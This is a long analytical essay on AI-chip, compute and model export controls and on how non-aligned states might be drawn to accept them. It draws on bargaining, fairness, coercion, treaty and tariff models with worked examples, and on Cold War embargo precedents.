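# Benefit-sharing and the response of non-aligned states to export controls on AI chips, compute and models

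## What is controlled, who controls it and how other states can respond

Export controls on artificial intelligence are legal rules that ban the supply of advanced AI chips, chipmaking machines and, more recently, AI models to certain countries, companies or persons, or require a license for it. The United States writes most of these rules, and China is their main target. A few other states, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, supply essential parts of the chip industry and help apply the rules, forming a controlling coalition with the United States. The conduct of the many states outside this coalition matters because a Chinese company that cannot buy a chip from an American seller may be able to buy or rent it in a third country. Benefit-sharing means deliberately giving other states AI resources, access to AI systems or part of the proceeds, and some of its advocates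 see it as a way to win over states outside the coalition. It is an open question whether this works, or whether states cooperate mainly because of threats and alliances.

### Why chips can be controlled

An AI chip is a processor built for the enormous number of simple calculations that AI models require. Compute is the computing power these chips supply, and users can own the chips or rent time on them in a data centre. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few organisations can assemble enough compute to train one, so whoever limits the supply of chips also limits who can build frontier models.

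Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, since an algorithm or a dataset can be sent across a border as a file. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by an extremely concentrated supply chain. This means that officials can find chips, count them and keep them from particular buyers, and have only a few sellers to watch. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes up the same list of properties.

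The number of suppliers depends on the production step. The research group Epoch AI lists three inputs to a frontier AI chip: the logic die that does the calculating, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, carries out about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's market share, adds the squares and multiplies the sum by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms make, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, about 90% of it TSMC's, scores 8,100. The extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits all come from one Dutch company, ASML, so that step scores 10,000. Nuclear technology, the usual comparison,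 is less concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear supplier states monitor.

Models are less concentrated than chips. Akimitsu finds a usage-based concentration index of only about 1,150 for frontier models, roughly what nine equal firms would produce. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download drew about 66% of activity in July 2026, though one platform may not represent overall use. A state that loses access to American models can download a substitute, which is much easier than replacing American-designed chips. China also holds chokepoints. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023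 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Third countries can therefore come under pressure from both the United States and China.

Sources disagree about how long the coalition's position will last. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* expects little change for the foreseeable future, since the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, treats the American lead as current but not guaranteed, and adds that running a finished model may need fewer cutting-edge chips than training one. The two views are compatible, because China could remain behind at the frontier and still sell products good enough for a ministry that wants a working chatbot.

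### How far American law reaches

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, administers the controls, mainly through licences. A licence is official permission to supply something when the rules would otherwise forbid it. Whether a supplier needs one can depend on the chip's destination country, where the customer has its headquarters, or how the customer intends to use the chip.

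Most advanced chips never pass through the United States, so an ordinary export law would not cover them. The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, extends American export law to some items made abroad. Under the version for advanced computing in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, the item must be going to a destination that the rule covers. Broadly, it must also depend on American technology, software or equipment and perform above a set level. Since chipmakers everywhere rely on American tools or design software at some point, a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and a Malaysian firm resells can still need a licence from Washington.

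Export controls need cooperation from other states as well as legal reach. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, the states that produce key parts of the supply chain take part because they share concerns about Chinese capabilities and are allied with the United States. Even these states face pressure from a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act. It would use the foreign direct product rule to push allies towards controls on chipmaking equipment comparable to the American ones, as the consultancy Capstone explains in *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*.

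Export controls become harder to enforce after a chip is sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls only work if someone can check who uses the chip, detect its passage through third countries and stop forbidden users from reaching the same compute through the cloud. The controls provide none of these abilities. Customs officers, company registries and data-centre inspectors could provide some of them, but those in a third country answer to its government.

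### Diversion, remote access and the measure of a chip

Diversion means passing controlled chips to a forbidden user through a third country. Remote access, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it, means using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. The hardware stays where it is, so no smuggling is needed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened sales to China, and that data centres there rented compute to Chinese companies. Some chips probably went on to China as well, but companies that could apparently rent compute legally had little reason to smuggle chips.

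The rules use total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips count as advanced. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Regulators can also add up the TPP of all the chips that serve a customer. The November 2026 rule sets the threshold for rented compute at 12 million TPP. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips at roughly 16,000 TPP each, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

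The United States imposed its first broad limits on chip sales to China in October 2022, then tightened and extended them a year later. In December 2024 it added controls on chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A directive in June 2026 led to the withdrawal of frontier models from foreign users, and the rule of November 2026 dealt with remote access and with diversion through five named countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an uneven path but a clear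 long-term trend towards wider controls. A third country considering whether to enforce these rules therefore has to guess which of them will still hold in two years.

### Which states are non-aligned

"Non-aligned" historically refers to the Non-Aligned Movement, which states that wanted to join neither Cold War bloc founded in 1961 and which still has about 120 members. It can also describe a state that now belongs fully to neither the American nor the Chinese technology bloc. The two groups only partly overlap. India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia fit both descriptions, while Brazil is only an observer in the Movement. Türkiye belongs to NATO and not to the Movement, but Winter-Levy groups it with India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as countries with weaker alignment to American interests and more transactional foreign policies.

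From here on, "non-aligned" refers to a state's present position, which matters more than membership for the chip controls. A state can join the American-led Pax Silica or China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and still deal with the other side, so joining does not settle its position. Keeping ties with both blocs to avoid depending on either is known as hedging. Saudi Arabia was hedging in 2024, when it sought American chips while expanding joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime and investing $400 million in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu.

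### Five responses

A government outside the coalition can respond to the controls in at least five ways:

- **Joint enforcement:** it adopts similar controls, shares customs data or prosecutes smugglers.
- **Compliance:** it respects the licence conditions on its own territory and goes no further.
- **Passive tolerance of evasion:** it does not ask where imported servers end up.
- **Diplomatic opposition:** it contests the rules in public or in negotiations.
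- **Purchase of rival chips:** it turns to another supplier, at present mostly a Chinese one such as Huawei.

Joint enforcement and compliance count as acceptance. The other three responses count as resistance only when a state adopts them in reaction to the controls. A ministry that buys Huawei chips because they are cheap is not resisting, though US officials may see it differently. In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating American export controls, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

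The list runs roughly from the most to the least welcome response in Washington, but the less welcome responses don't always do more damage to the controls. Public protest may do no damage, and allies protest too. Morrison Foerster notes that the Trump administration shelved the AI Diffusion Rule amid complaints from American partners and allies, some of whom were enforcing other chip controls at the time. Passive tolerance is quiet but can defeat the controls entirely, which may be why the US government, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), threatens consequences for "countries that tolerate evasion". One state can also combine several responses. For example, its trade ministry may object while its customs service cooperates and its state-owned telecoms company orders from Huawei.

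Tolerance of evasion is also hard to identify because the rules have been unclear. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not in itself subject to its regulations, according to WilmerHale. It now maintains, according to National Law Review, that its 2023 rule already covered chips exported to third countries for renting to Chinese firms. A government that let data centres rent out such chips in 2024 was complying under the earlier reading but tolerating evasion under the later one. Anyone who classifies states by their conduct has to say which reading applies.

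### What the coalition can share

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish between sharing the resources for developing AI, access to finished AI systems, and the financial proceeds. They add that states and companies could also share governance. This belongs in a separate category because a state may object less to its allotment of chips than to having had no say in it. The first objection concerns distributive fairness, or how gains and burdens are divided, and the second concerns procedural fairness, or how rules are made and applied. A UN body examined seven major AI governance instruments and found that only the G7 countries were party to all of them, while 118 countries were party to none.

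| What is shared | Examples | Effect on the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Chips, cloud credits, data, training for engineers, knowledge of training methods | More independence if the recipient owns the chips and keeps its engineers; dependence if it rents |
| Access to AI systems | Applications, paid connections to a developer's servers, downloadable models | Mostly dependence; downloadable models are the exception |
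| Financial proceeds | A share of company profits, larger aid budgets, a global fund | Freedom to choose, but no technical capacity unless the recipient buys it; exposure if payments stop |
| A voice in decisions | Seats in the bodies that set safety and access rules | No capacity, but influence over the terms, including those for withdrawal |

It matters a great deal whether a supplier can withdraw access once another state has come to depend on it. Dennis and colleagues list the provider's ability to adjust or withdraw cloud compute as needed among its advantages. For the recipient, this is the main risk, and they acknowledge elsewhere that a state which plans around promised benefits and then loses them may end up more vulnerable than before. Owned chips are safer, but they age, and their replacements need new licences. They are also of little use without people to run them, and reportedly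 only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still working there in 2022.

Supplier and recipient may therefore want opposite things from the same programme. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of the study, observe that a state seeking self-determination will see dependence as a drawback, while a frontier state with geopolitical aims may see it as an advantage. A coalition that wants lasting leverage has reason to offer rented compute and hosted models, the forms least likely to satisfy a government that worries about being cut off.

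### Persuaded, paid or threatened

In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, The Vanguard USA reported. This looks like a step towards compliance, but the government could have introduced much the same rule for any of several reasons. It may have become convinced that diversion is a real danger, wanted to protect its supply of American chips, or feared the penalties that Washington was preparing. Since the rule also covers power use, it may have been partly about the electricity grid.

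Offers of benefits and threats can also be hard to tell apart. Dennis and colleagues describe how a frontier state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. The recipient gains compared with the day before the offer, but compared with a world without the restriction, it has made concessions to get what it would have had anyway. Anyone who claims that benefits produced acceptance needs to state which of these baselines they are using.

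The three motives do predict different conduct later. A persuaded government should keep enforcing when nobody checks and after the benefits end, while one that complied for the benefits should enforce less once they end. A threatened government should do the visible minimum while it looks for other suppliers. These differences take years to appear, and the American rules have rarely stayed the same that long. Comparing states is quicker, but suppliers offer the most to governments they already trust, so benefits and compliance would go together even if the benefits had changed nobody's mind.

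## Economic and bargaining models of when a state accepts controls

Economists have formal models of why a state gives in to a stronger one, joins its bloc or signs a treaty. The models deal with payment systems, tariffs and pollution rather than AI chips, so anyone who applies them to export controls has to argue that the cases are alike. They are still useful because whether shared benefits lead a state to accept controls depends on a few quantities, some of which can have opposing effects.

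### The participation condition

Suppose the coalition offers a state access to advanced chips and models on condition that the state enforces the controls. A government that looks only at its own gains should accept if

A(1 − p) − pL − C ≥ O

A is the value of access, and p is the chance that the supplier later withdraws it. L is the further loss the state suffers if that happens, for example from data centres it can no longer upgrade. C is the cost of compliance, which includes inspectors' wages, lost business with Chinese customers and any retaliation from Beijing. O is the outside option, or what the state would have if it refused. Economists call this kind of inequality a participation constraint.

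With A = 10, L = 5, C = 3 and O = 4, in arbitrary units, acceptance would be worth 10 − 3 = 7 if access were certain, compared with 4 for refusing. Each rise of 0.1 in p, the chance of a cut-off, lowers the value of acceptance by 1.5, of which 1 is expected access and 0.5 is expected loss. Acceptance is worth 4 at p = 0.2, so the state refuses if its government thinks the chance of a cut-off is above one in five, even though certain access would nearly double its payoff.

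Rearranging the inequality gives the highest risk the state will bear, (A − C − O)/(A + L). The table changes one or two quantities at a time.

| Change from the starting case | Highest p at which the state accepts |
|---|---|
| None (A = 10, L = 5, C = 3, O = 4) | 0.20 |
| More valuable access (A = 12) | 0.29 |
| Cheaper compliance (C = 1) | 0.33 |
| A penalty for refusing (O = 2) | 0.33 |
| A better rival supplier (O = 6) | 0.07 |
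| More valuable access and much deeper dependence (A = 12, L = 15) | 0.19 |

A benefit of 2 has slightly less effect than a penalty of 2 or a saving of 2 in compliance costs, because the state enjoys the benefit only while access lasts. The bottom row is awkward for advocates of benefit-sharing because, at a withdrawal risk of 20%, an extra unit of access makes the offer less attractive if it adds more than four units to the loss on withdrawal. A national health service built around one company's hosted model might do that. Training for engineers would not, since they keep what they have learned after access is withdrawn.

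Payment, threat and persuasion each change a term in the condition. A payment raises A and a threat lowers O. Persuasion lowers a government's estimate of C, perhaps below zero, because the government comes to want to stop diversion anyway. The coalition could also change p by promising convincingly not to withdraw access. This requires no chips, but the coalition would give up leverage, which is also why other governments find such promises hard to believe.

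All of this treats the state as a single decision-maker that weighs gains and losses equally. A cautious government would set its limit below 0.2. The condition also leaves out any concern the state has about what the other side gets.

### Refusing a profitable deal

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed that some people care about the gap between their own payoff and others'. In their model, a person's satisfaction is their own payoff, minus one weight times how far they are behind, minus another weight times how far they are ahead. Only the weight on being behind matters here, since a small state bargaining with the coalition's leader is never ahead.

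With that weight at 0.5 and no risk of withdrawal, the state gets 7 if it accepts and 4 if it refuses, as before. The leader gets 15 if the state accepts.

| Outcome | State's payoff | Leader's payoff | Worth to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 7 | 15 | 7 − 0.5 × 8 = 3 |
| Refuses, and the leader suffers | 4 | 5 | 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 |
| Refuses, and the leader is unaffected | 4 | 15 | 4 − 0.5 × 11 = −1.5 |
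| Accepts, with a transfer of 0.25 | 7.25 | 14.75 | 7.25 − 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.5 |

If refusal cuts the leader's payoff to 5, the state rejects a deal that would have left it 3 units richer. A transfer of only 0.25 from the leader makes accepting as good as refusing, so the state accepts. This small transfer is enough because it narrows the gap by both raising the state's payoff and lowering the leader's, and each unit transferred is worth two to the state. If refusal leaves the leader at 15, the state accepts the original terms, however unfair they seem, because refusing would leave it poorer and further behind.

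Unfairness therefore matters most where refusal hurts the coalition. In this example the state refuses only if doing so would bring the leader below 6, a loss of more than 9 of its 15 units. Hardly any state could cause that loss by declining to buy American chips, but a transit hub might if it stopped checking where servers go. Fehr and Schmidt start from a similar contrast, that people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when two parties bargain alone. A coalition selling to dozens of interchangeable small customers is close to the market case, while its negotiation with the port through which most diverted servers pass is much more like a two-party bargain.

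The result is sensitive to the weight. With these payoffs, the state refuses only if the weight exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean of 0.467, with a 95% interval from 0.302 to 0.642. The average person in that literature would refuse, but someone at the low end of the interval would accept. The estimates are for individuals, including participants in laboratory tests of fairness, and a cabinet may well behave differently. The example does show that a leader who misjudges the other side's sense of fairness can lose 10 units by offering a quarter of a unit too little.

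### Why threats can weaken the side that makes them

Governments can change their outside option, treated as fixed so far, by building up domestic industry or courting another supplier, and they may start long before anyone threatens them. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models the consequences. In it, one dominant country, the hegemon, controls an input that others want. The main example is American financial services, which become more useful to each bank as more banks use them.

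In the model, governments first tax or subsidise their own firms' use of the hegemon's service and of a domestic substitute. The hegemon then makes every foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer, under which the firm meets its demands or loses the service. Firms accept or refuse, and then produce. The hegemon can demand at most the difference between what a firm earns with the service and without it. An unrestrained hegemon demands the full difference, which leaves firms that accept no better off than if they had refused.

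Governments foresee that their firms will keep only the value of their outside option, so they try to improve that option. Any use of the hegemon's service draws users away from the home substitute, which makes the substitute worse. In the simplest version of the model, every government therefore bans the foreign service and subsidises its own. The hegemon ends up with no power, and every country is worse off than if coercion had been impossible. Protective measures in one country can also lead others to withdraw further, which Clayton and colleagues call a "fragmentation doom loop". They describe complete separation as an extreme outcome, and in their general model countries only tend towards it.

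The hegemon can avoid this by committing to a cap on the share it takes of what firms earn with its service. If the cap is low enough, other countries keep using the service, and both they and the hegemon do better than without the commitment. This can hold even if the rule applies only to the hegemon. For chip controls, this is probably the most useful result in the theory, because it gives the coalition a selfish reason to leave other states part of the gains. But the commitment has to be binding. If the current administration or the next can cancel it, other governments have nearly as much reason to protect themselves as before.

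Clayton and colleagues also note that offers which make membership of the network more attractive cause less fragmentation than threats of exclusion, though they deepen dependence. But in the same theory, the hegemon has a reason to keep prices low to create dependence, because cheap exports discourage other countries from developing alternatives. Clayton and colleagues give subsidised Chinese manufacturing as an example. A finance ministry that receives a cheap offer of compute therefore can't tell from the price whether the supplier is being generous or preparing to make demands later.

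In the model, a hegemon's power rises very steeply as it approaches full control of an input. Suppose buyers can switch between foreign sources moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 2). If suppliers with a share s of foreign supply cut a country off, the effective price of its foreign inputs is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). The price rises to about 6.7 times its former level when s is 85% and to 20 times when s is 95%, so having another ten points of supply outside the hegemon's control lowers the price after a cutoff by two-thirds. Clayton and colleagues make the same point about coalition membership. In finance, the American-led coalition often controls over 80 or 90% of what a country buys from abroad, so persuading Singapore to join would add considerably to the coalition's power.

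For chips, this means that a rival supplier could weaken the coalition's bargaining position without coming close to matching Nvidia. A modest share of usable supply would be enough. How much Chinese chips now provide is an empirical question. AI chips plausibly have the property the model depends on, since a chip becomes more useful as more programmers write software for it. But Clayton and colleagues estimate power from 2019 trade in finance and goods, and they don't cover competition between several hegemons. That omission is serious here because a state that gives up American chips usually has no domestic substitute, and if it buys from Huawei it exchanges one supplier that could cut it off for another. O in the participation condition then also includes the risk of being cut off.

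### What it costs to win a state over

*Optimal Tariffs with Geopolitical Alignment* (Becko, Grossman and Helpman, 2025) includes a second great power in its model. A large country offers low tariffs to small states that align with it and charges all others a standard tariff. A small state aligns if the extra export income exceeds its cost of alignment, which covers policy concessions, compromises in foreign affairs and discomfort with the large country's values or regime. This cost varies by state and can be negative for one that wants military protection.

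Becko and colleagues compare two ways of making the offer. Under a strict reading of world trade rules, the large country must offer all its partners the same terms, which are free trade. Under a loose reading, it can tailor each deal. Among the states it still wants to win over, it then gives the best terms to those with the highest costs of alignment. States that would have joined anyway pay the tariff that suits the large country best. Tailoring attracts more allies than uniform terms do, and the states left outside face a higher tariff.

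When there are two great powers, pressure from one can push non-aligned states toward the other. Non-aligned states pay both powers' tariffs, while a state aligned with the rival pays only one. If the first power raises its tariff, non-aligned exporters may suffer more than the rival's partners do, and some non-aligned states then gain by joining the rival. Others join the first power, so the net effect depends on how many states were already close to joining each side.

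Becko and colleagues calibrated their model with votes in the United Nations General Assembly. For the late 1990s, with the United States as sole hegemon, they calculate that the ideal American tariff on non-aligned states was 22.6%, compared with 9.7% if the United States placed no value on alignment. For the early 2020s, the ideal tariffs are 12.4% for the United States and 7.0% for China. The American tariff falls mainly because few states are now close to switching. Even in the 1990s case, the tariffs and trade agreements together raise the aligned countries' share of world GDP only from 50.7% to 52.7%. If alignment over chips works in a similar way, moderate inducements will change few states' positions, and the coalition should care a great deal about which states those are.

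Malaysia, one of the examples, voted with the United States on 23.7% of resolutions between 2021 and 2024 and would have to reach 50.4% to count as aligned. Becko and colleagues estimate that this shift would cost 3.4% of Malaysian GDP, or about $13.5 billion. They acknowledge that the figure is rough. They derive it from research on how much additional American aid goes to UN Security Council members that vote with the United States, and they assume that alignment costs a country the same in the General Assembly as in the Council. The estimate is also for a general change of foreign policy. Inspecting server shipments is a far narrower request, and would probably cost Malaysia much less.

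### Treaties, free riders and clubs

In the tariff model, the large country bargains with each state separately. But export controls are partly a joint effort, because one participant's restraint achieves little if another sells. The economics of treaties addresses this joint problem.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models agreements that no outside authority can enforce. If z countries cooperate, each receives −c + dz, where c is its cost of cooperating and d is its gain from each cooperating country. A country that stays out receives bz, because it shares in the benefits without bearing the cost. Barrett assumes that c is larger than d, so no country would cooperate alone, and that d is at least as large as b.

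If c = 3.5 and b = d = 1, four cooperating countries get 0.5 each. If one leaves, the other three would get −0.5 each by continuing, so they stop and everyone gets zero. The agreement holds because leaving gains a country nothing. Five cooperating countries would get 1.5 each. But if one leaves, the other four still get 0.5 each by continuing, so they do, and the deserter gets 4. The larger agreement would do more good, but it does not hold because the remaining countries would rather keep cooperating than punish a deserter by stopping.

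Barrett proves more generally that the more countries can sustain full cooperation, the smaller the total gains from it, so some 200 countries can sustain it only where the gains are small. His earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), similarly used two different models to show that self-enforcing agreements do little better than no agreement where many countries share a resource. In the later paper, he discusses the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as the exception, which restricted trade with countries outside it.

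Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, builds on that kind of exclusion. A club gives its members something that it can withhold from others, or charges outsiders a penalty. In his climate policy calculations, coalitions without penalties are stable only if they cut emissions very little, while small trade penalties on outsiders can sustain a large coalition with deep cuts. Such a penalty lowers O in the participation condition.

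Chip controls look well suited to a club, because sellers can refuse a particular buyer, whereas no country can be excluded from a stable climate. But the countries in Barrett's model all want the common good and would just like others to pay for it. Many non-aligned governments attach no value to slowing Chinese AI, and some would rather have two strong suppliers than one. They aren't free riders, and a share in the controls' success won't attract them, so the coalition has to offer something else they want.

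The other difference concerns cheating. Barrett argues that a punishment strong enough to keep countries from leaving an agreement will also keep them from breaking it. This holds if other members can see who is breaking the rules. A state that signs up to chip controls but doesn't inspect shipments keeps its access, avoids most of the burden of compliance and may go unnoticed for years. Such a member may be worse for the coalition than a state that openly refuses, because the coalition would at least watch the refusing state's imports.

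### The value of waiting

Many governments neither accept nor refuse controls. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, explains this as a rational response to uncertainty about which technologies, standards and alliances will last. Joining a bloc has costs that a state can't recover, such as the cost of setting up new supply chains and regulations, and an early choice may lock it in. On this account, delay and hedging work like insurance because they keep later choices open.

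The numbers from the participation condition show how large this effect can be. Suppose a government doesn't know whether its supplier is reliable, with p = 0, or erratic, with p = 0.4, and the two are equally likely. The average risk is 0.2, so signing now is worth 4, the same as refusing. If the government waits until it knows, it signs with a reliable supplier and gets 7, or turns down an erratic one and gets 4, for an average of 5.5. Waiting is worth 1.5 more than signing now, less any loss from the delay. If the erratic supplier had p = 0.3 instead, signing now would be worth 4.75, which is better than refusing, but waiting would still be worth 5.5 before any loss from the delay.

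Frequent changes in American rules can therefore make governments hesitate even when they find the present terms attractive. Steadier rules would help, and so would agreements that are easy to leave, since states would have less reason to put off joining them. Tran's comparison of South Korea and Singapore fits this. South Korea's strength is in chip factories, which are expensive and hard to redirect, and it delays committing. Singapore's is in data governance, standards and digital infrastructure, where partnerships are easier to reverse, and it makes specific commitments to several powers at once.

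The South Korean example also shows the risk of waiting. After the American controls of 2022 and 2023, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories. Tran calls these waivers "real options", a term from finance for the right to put off an investment decision. They gave Seoul time, but they depended on American discretion, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. Tran adds that too much pressure from Washington could drive Seoul towards Beijing, while too much leniency weakens discipline in the coalition.

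The account gives a persuasive reason why a sensible government might stall, but it is harder to test as an explanation of what governments do. Tran uses network theory as a guide to thinking rather than as a formal model, relies on three country studies, and doesn't claim that the governments followed a deliberate strategy. Bureaucratic delay, a divided cabinet and careful hedging would all look much the same from outside. South Korea also belongs to the controlling coalition, so its bargaining power is weak evidence of what Kenya or Peru could get by waiting.

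### How a coalition holds or comes apart

Together, the models suggest several things that could happen as a coalition tries to expand. Nobody has combined them into a single model of chip controls, so what follows applies their logic to that case.

If Chinese buyers can obtain chips through any of several hubs, closing one mostly moves the trade to the others, which is the familiar problem of leakage. If diverted trade brings in 12 units a year, four open hubs sharing it equally would earn 3 each, while the last open hub would earn all 12. The coalition therefore gets little for the money it spends on the first three states, and the fourth is both the most important to win over and the most expensive. Each new member makes the next one harder to recruit, contrary to the usual hope that recruitment gets easier.

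That hope has some basis where states are choosing a long-term supplier rather than profiting from transit. A rival chip ecosystem improves as it gains customers, so each refusal makes refusing more attractive to other states. In a hypothetical group of ten identical states, accepting the controls is worth 5.5 to each. Refusing is worth 3 to a state if all the others accept, plus 0.5 for every other state that refuses. If nobody else refuses, a state is better off accepting. Once six others have refused, refusing is worth 6, so a seventh follows, and then the rest. Universal acceptance and universal refusal are both stable, but when the group is split near the middle, a fairly small shock can tip it toward either one. Smuggling attracts more attention, but tipping is the greater long-term danger to the controls because each refusal encourages more, whereas additional smuggling hubs compete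 for the same trade, which tends to limit leakage.

States may also hold out for better terms. In the model of Becko and colleagues, the large country knows what alignment costs each state, so no state can bluff. In practice, governments know their own costs better than Washington does. If the most reluctant states get the best terms, a government that was about to accept has reason to raise new objections, and earlier joiners have reason to ask to reopen their deals.

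The coalition may also end up rewarding lax enforcement. The fairness example and the leakage arithmetic both favour a transfer to the state whose refusal does the most damage. A government that already runs a strict customs service can do little damage, so it has little leverage. If its neighbour receives chips and investment in return for closing a loophole, other states have an incentive to keep or create loopholes of their own. The obvious remedy is to pay for verified enforcement on the same terms everywhere, including in states that were never a problem. Uniform terms also satisfy the demand that like cases be treated alike. But they cost more per state gained, and in the tariff model they bring in fewer allies than tailored deals do, so a coalition in a hurry will be tempted to bargain case by case.

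### Firms, ministries and beliefs

Most of these models treat a state as one actor with one payoff. In practice, the company that rents compute to a Chinese customer gets the income, while the government that must answer to Washington bears much of the risk. A deal that is good for the country can still fail because the ministry that would have to enforce it gains nothing, or because the firms that would lose business have allies in the cabinet. A deal can also succeed because it serves similarly narrow interests.

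*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) takes a step towards including firms by asking whether a hegemon should press foreign companies or their governments. Washington, for example, could press ASML to stop selling advanced chipmaking tools to China or press the Dutch government to forbid the sales. The model concerns a rival technology, such as Huawei equipment, that works better the more firms use it. When one firm gives it up under pressure, it becomes slightly less useful to all the others. No single firm takes that loss into account, so the hegemon can get more out of firms separately than the threat alone would justify. A government does take it into account, so it is harder to move. But the hegemon can threaten a government with harm to one industry to make it change the behaviour of another.

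Pressing firms works better when the rival technology depends heavily on the number of its users, while pressing the government works better when the hegemon is most anxious to keep that technology out. Both conditions seem to hold for AI chips, which may be why the United States presses both firms and governments. Clayton and colleagues suggest that the reasoning could extend to groups of states, with the European Union as the government and its members as the firms. A bloc that bargained as one would take into account how each member's giving in weakens the rest, but the hegemon could then combine all its threats in a single negotiation.

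The paper still assumes that the target government has full power over its own firms and doesn't intervene when the hegemon presses them. Clayton and colleagues list lobbying and weak policy instruments among the subjects for later work. For chip controls, weak instruments may matter as much as unwillingness. If a customs service lacks the staff to trace servers, bigger rewards or harsher threats won't enable it to do what its government has promised until inspectors are trained.

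All these models also leave out changes in belief. They assume that governments know what they want and respond to incentives. None allows for a minister who at first thinks the controls are a commercial manoeuvre and later concludes that the danger is real, or the reverse. Such a change would lower or raise C in every later negotiation, and it might outlast any particular bargain over chips.

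## Earlier technology controls and treaties that offered access in return

Evidence of what has influenced governments has to come from history, because formal models can only suggest what might influence them. The closest precedents for the chip controls are the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. In each case, a group of states offered outsiders goods, money or easier trade in return for accepting controls.

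| Arrangement | What outsiders could get | What they had to do | Who accepted, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal deals with neutral states | Continued American supplies | Stop re-exports to the Soviet bloc and limit their own strategic exports | Sweden and Switzerland, 1951 |
| Section 5(k) of American export law | Easier export licences | Run controls comparable to the West's | Switzerland, Sweden, Finland, Singapore and Austria, from 1986–87 |
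| Cray supercomputer sale | One machine | Accept American safeguards on its use | India, 1986–87 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Peaceful nuclear technology | Forgo nuclear weapons and admit inspectors | Over 140 signatories by 1991 |
| Nuclear suppliers' exemption | Civilian nuclear trade | Admit inspectors to civilian plants and align export controls | India, 2008 |
| Montreal Protocol | Money, extra time and trade with members | Phase out ozone-depleting chemicals | China, 1991; India, 1992 |

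### Neutral states in the Western embargo

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, to agree on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. COCOM began work around 1950, had no founding treaty and made decisions by consensus. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists 17 members: every NATO state except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

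Sweden and Switzerland could make many of the goods on COCOM's lists, but refused to join because they considered membership incompatible with neutrality. Jensen-Eriksen (2019), in *No room for neutrality?*, uses government archives from several countries to show that both applied much of the embargo anyway. In October 1950 Sweden agreed to stop re-exporting Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The United States wanted limits on Swedish products too, and withheld strategic materials until Sweden gave unofficial assurances in June 1951. Switzerland first capped its strategic exports to Eastern Europe at their 1949–50 level. That satisfied Britain and France, but the United States blocked many Swiss purchases until Switzerland orally agreed to a lower cap in July 1951.

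The neutrals mostly gained relief from a shortage that Washington had created. Jensen-Eriksen's simple explanation for their cooperation is that the United States would otherwise have retaliated, but he considers this incomplete because many of them also saw the Soviet Union as a threat. A British official suspected that the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians", and strongly anti-communist Finnish industrialists wanted to show that they belonged to the West. Threats and conviction both encouraged cooperation, so we can't tell from the record how far either would have worked alone.

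The deals were also largely secret. The Swedish government told companies to refuse orders from communist countries for goods on the embargo list and to blame a lack of capacity or raw materials. A researcher relying on Sweden's public statements in 1952 would have concluded that it rejected the embargo. Researchers could easily misclassify a government that criticises the chip controls today in the same way.

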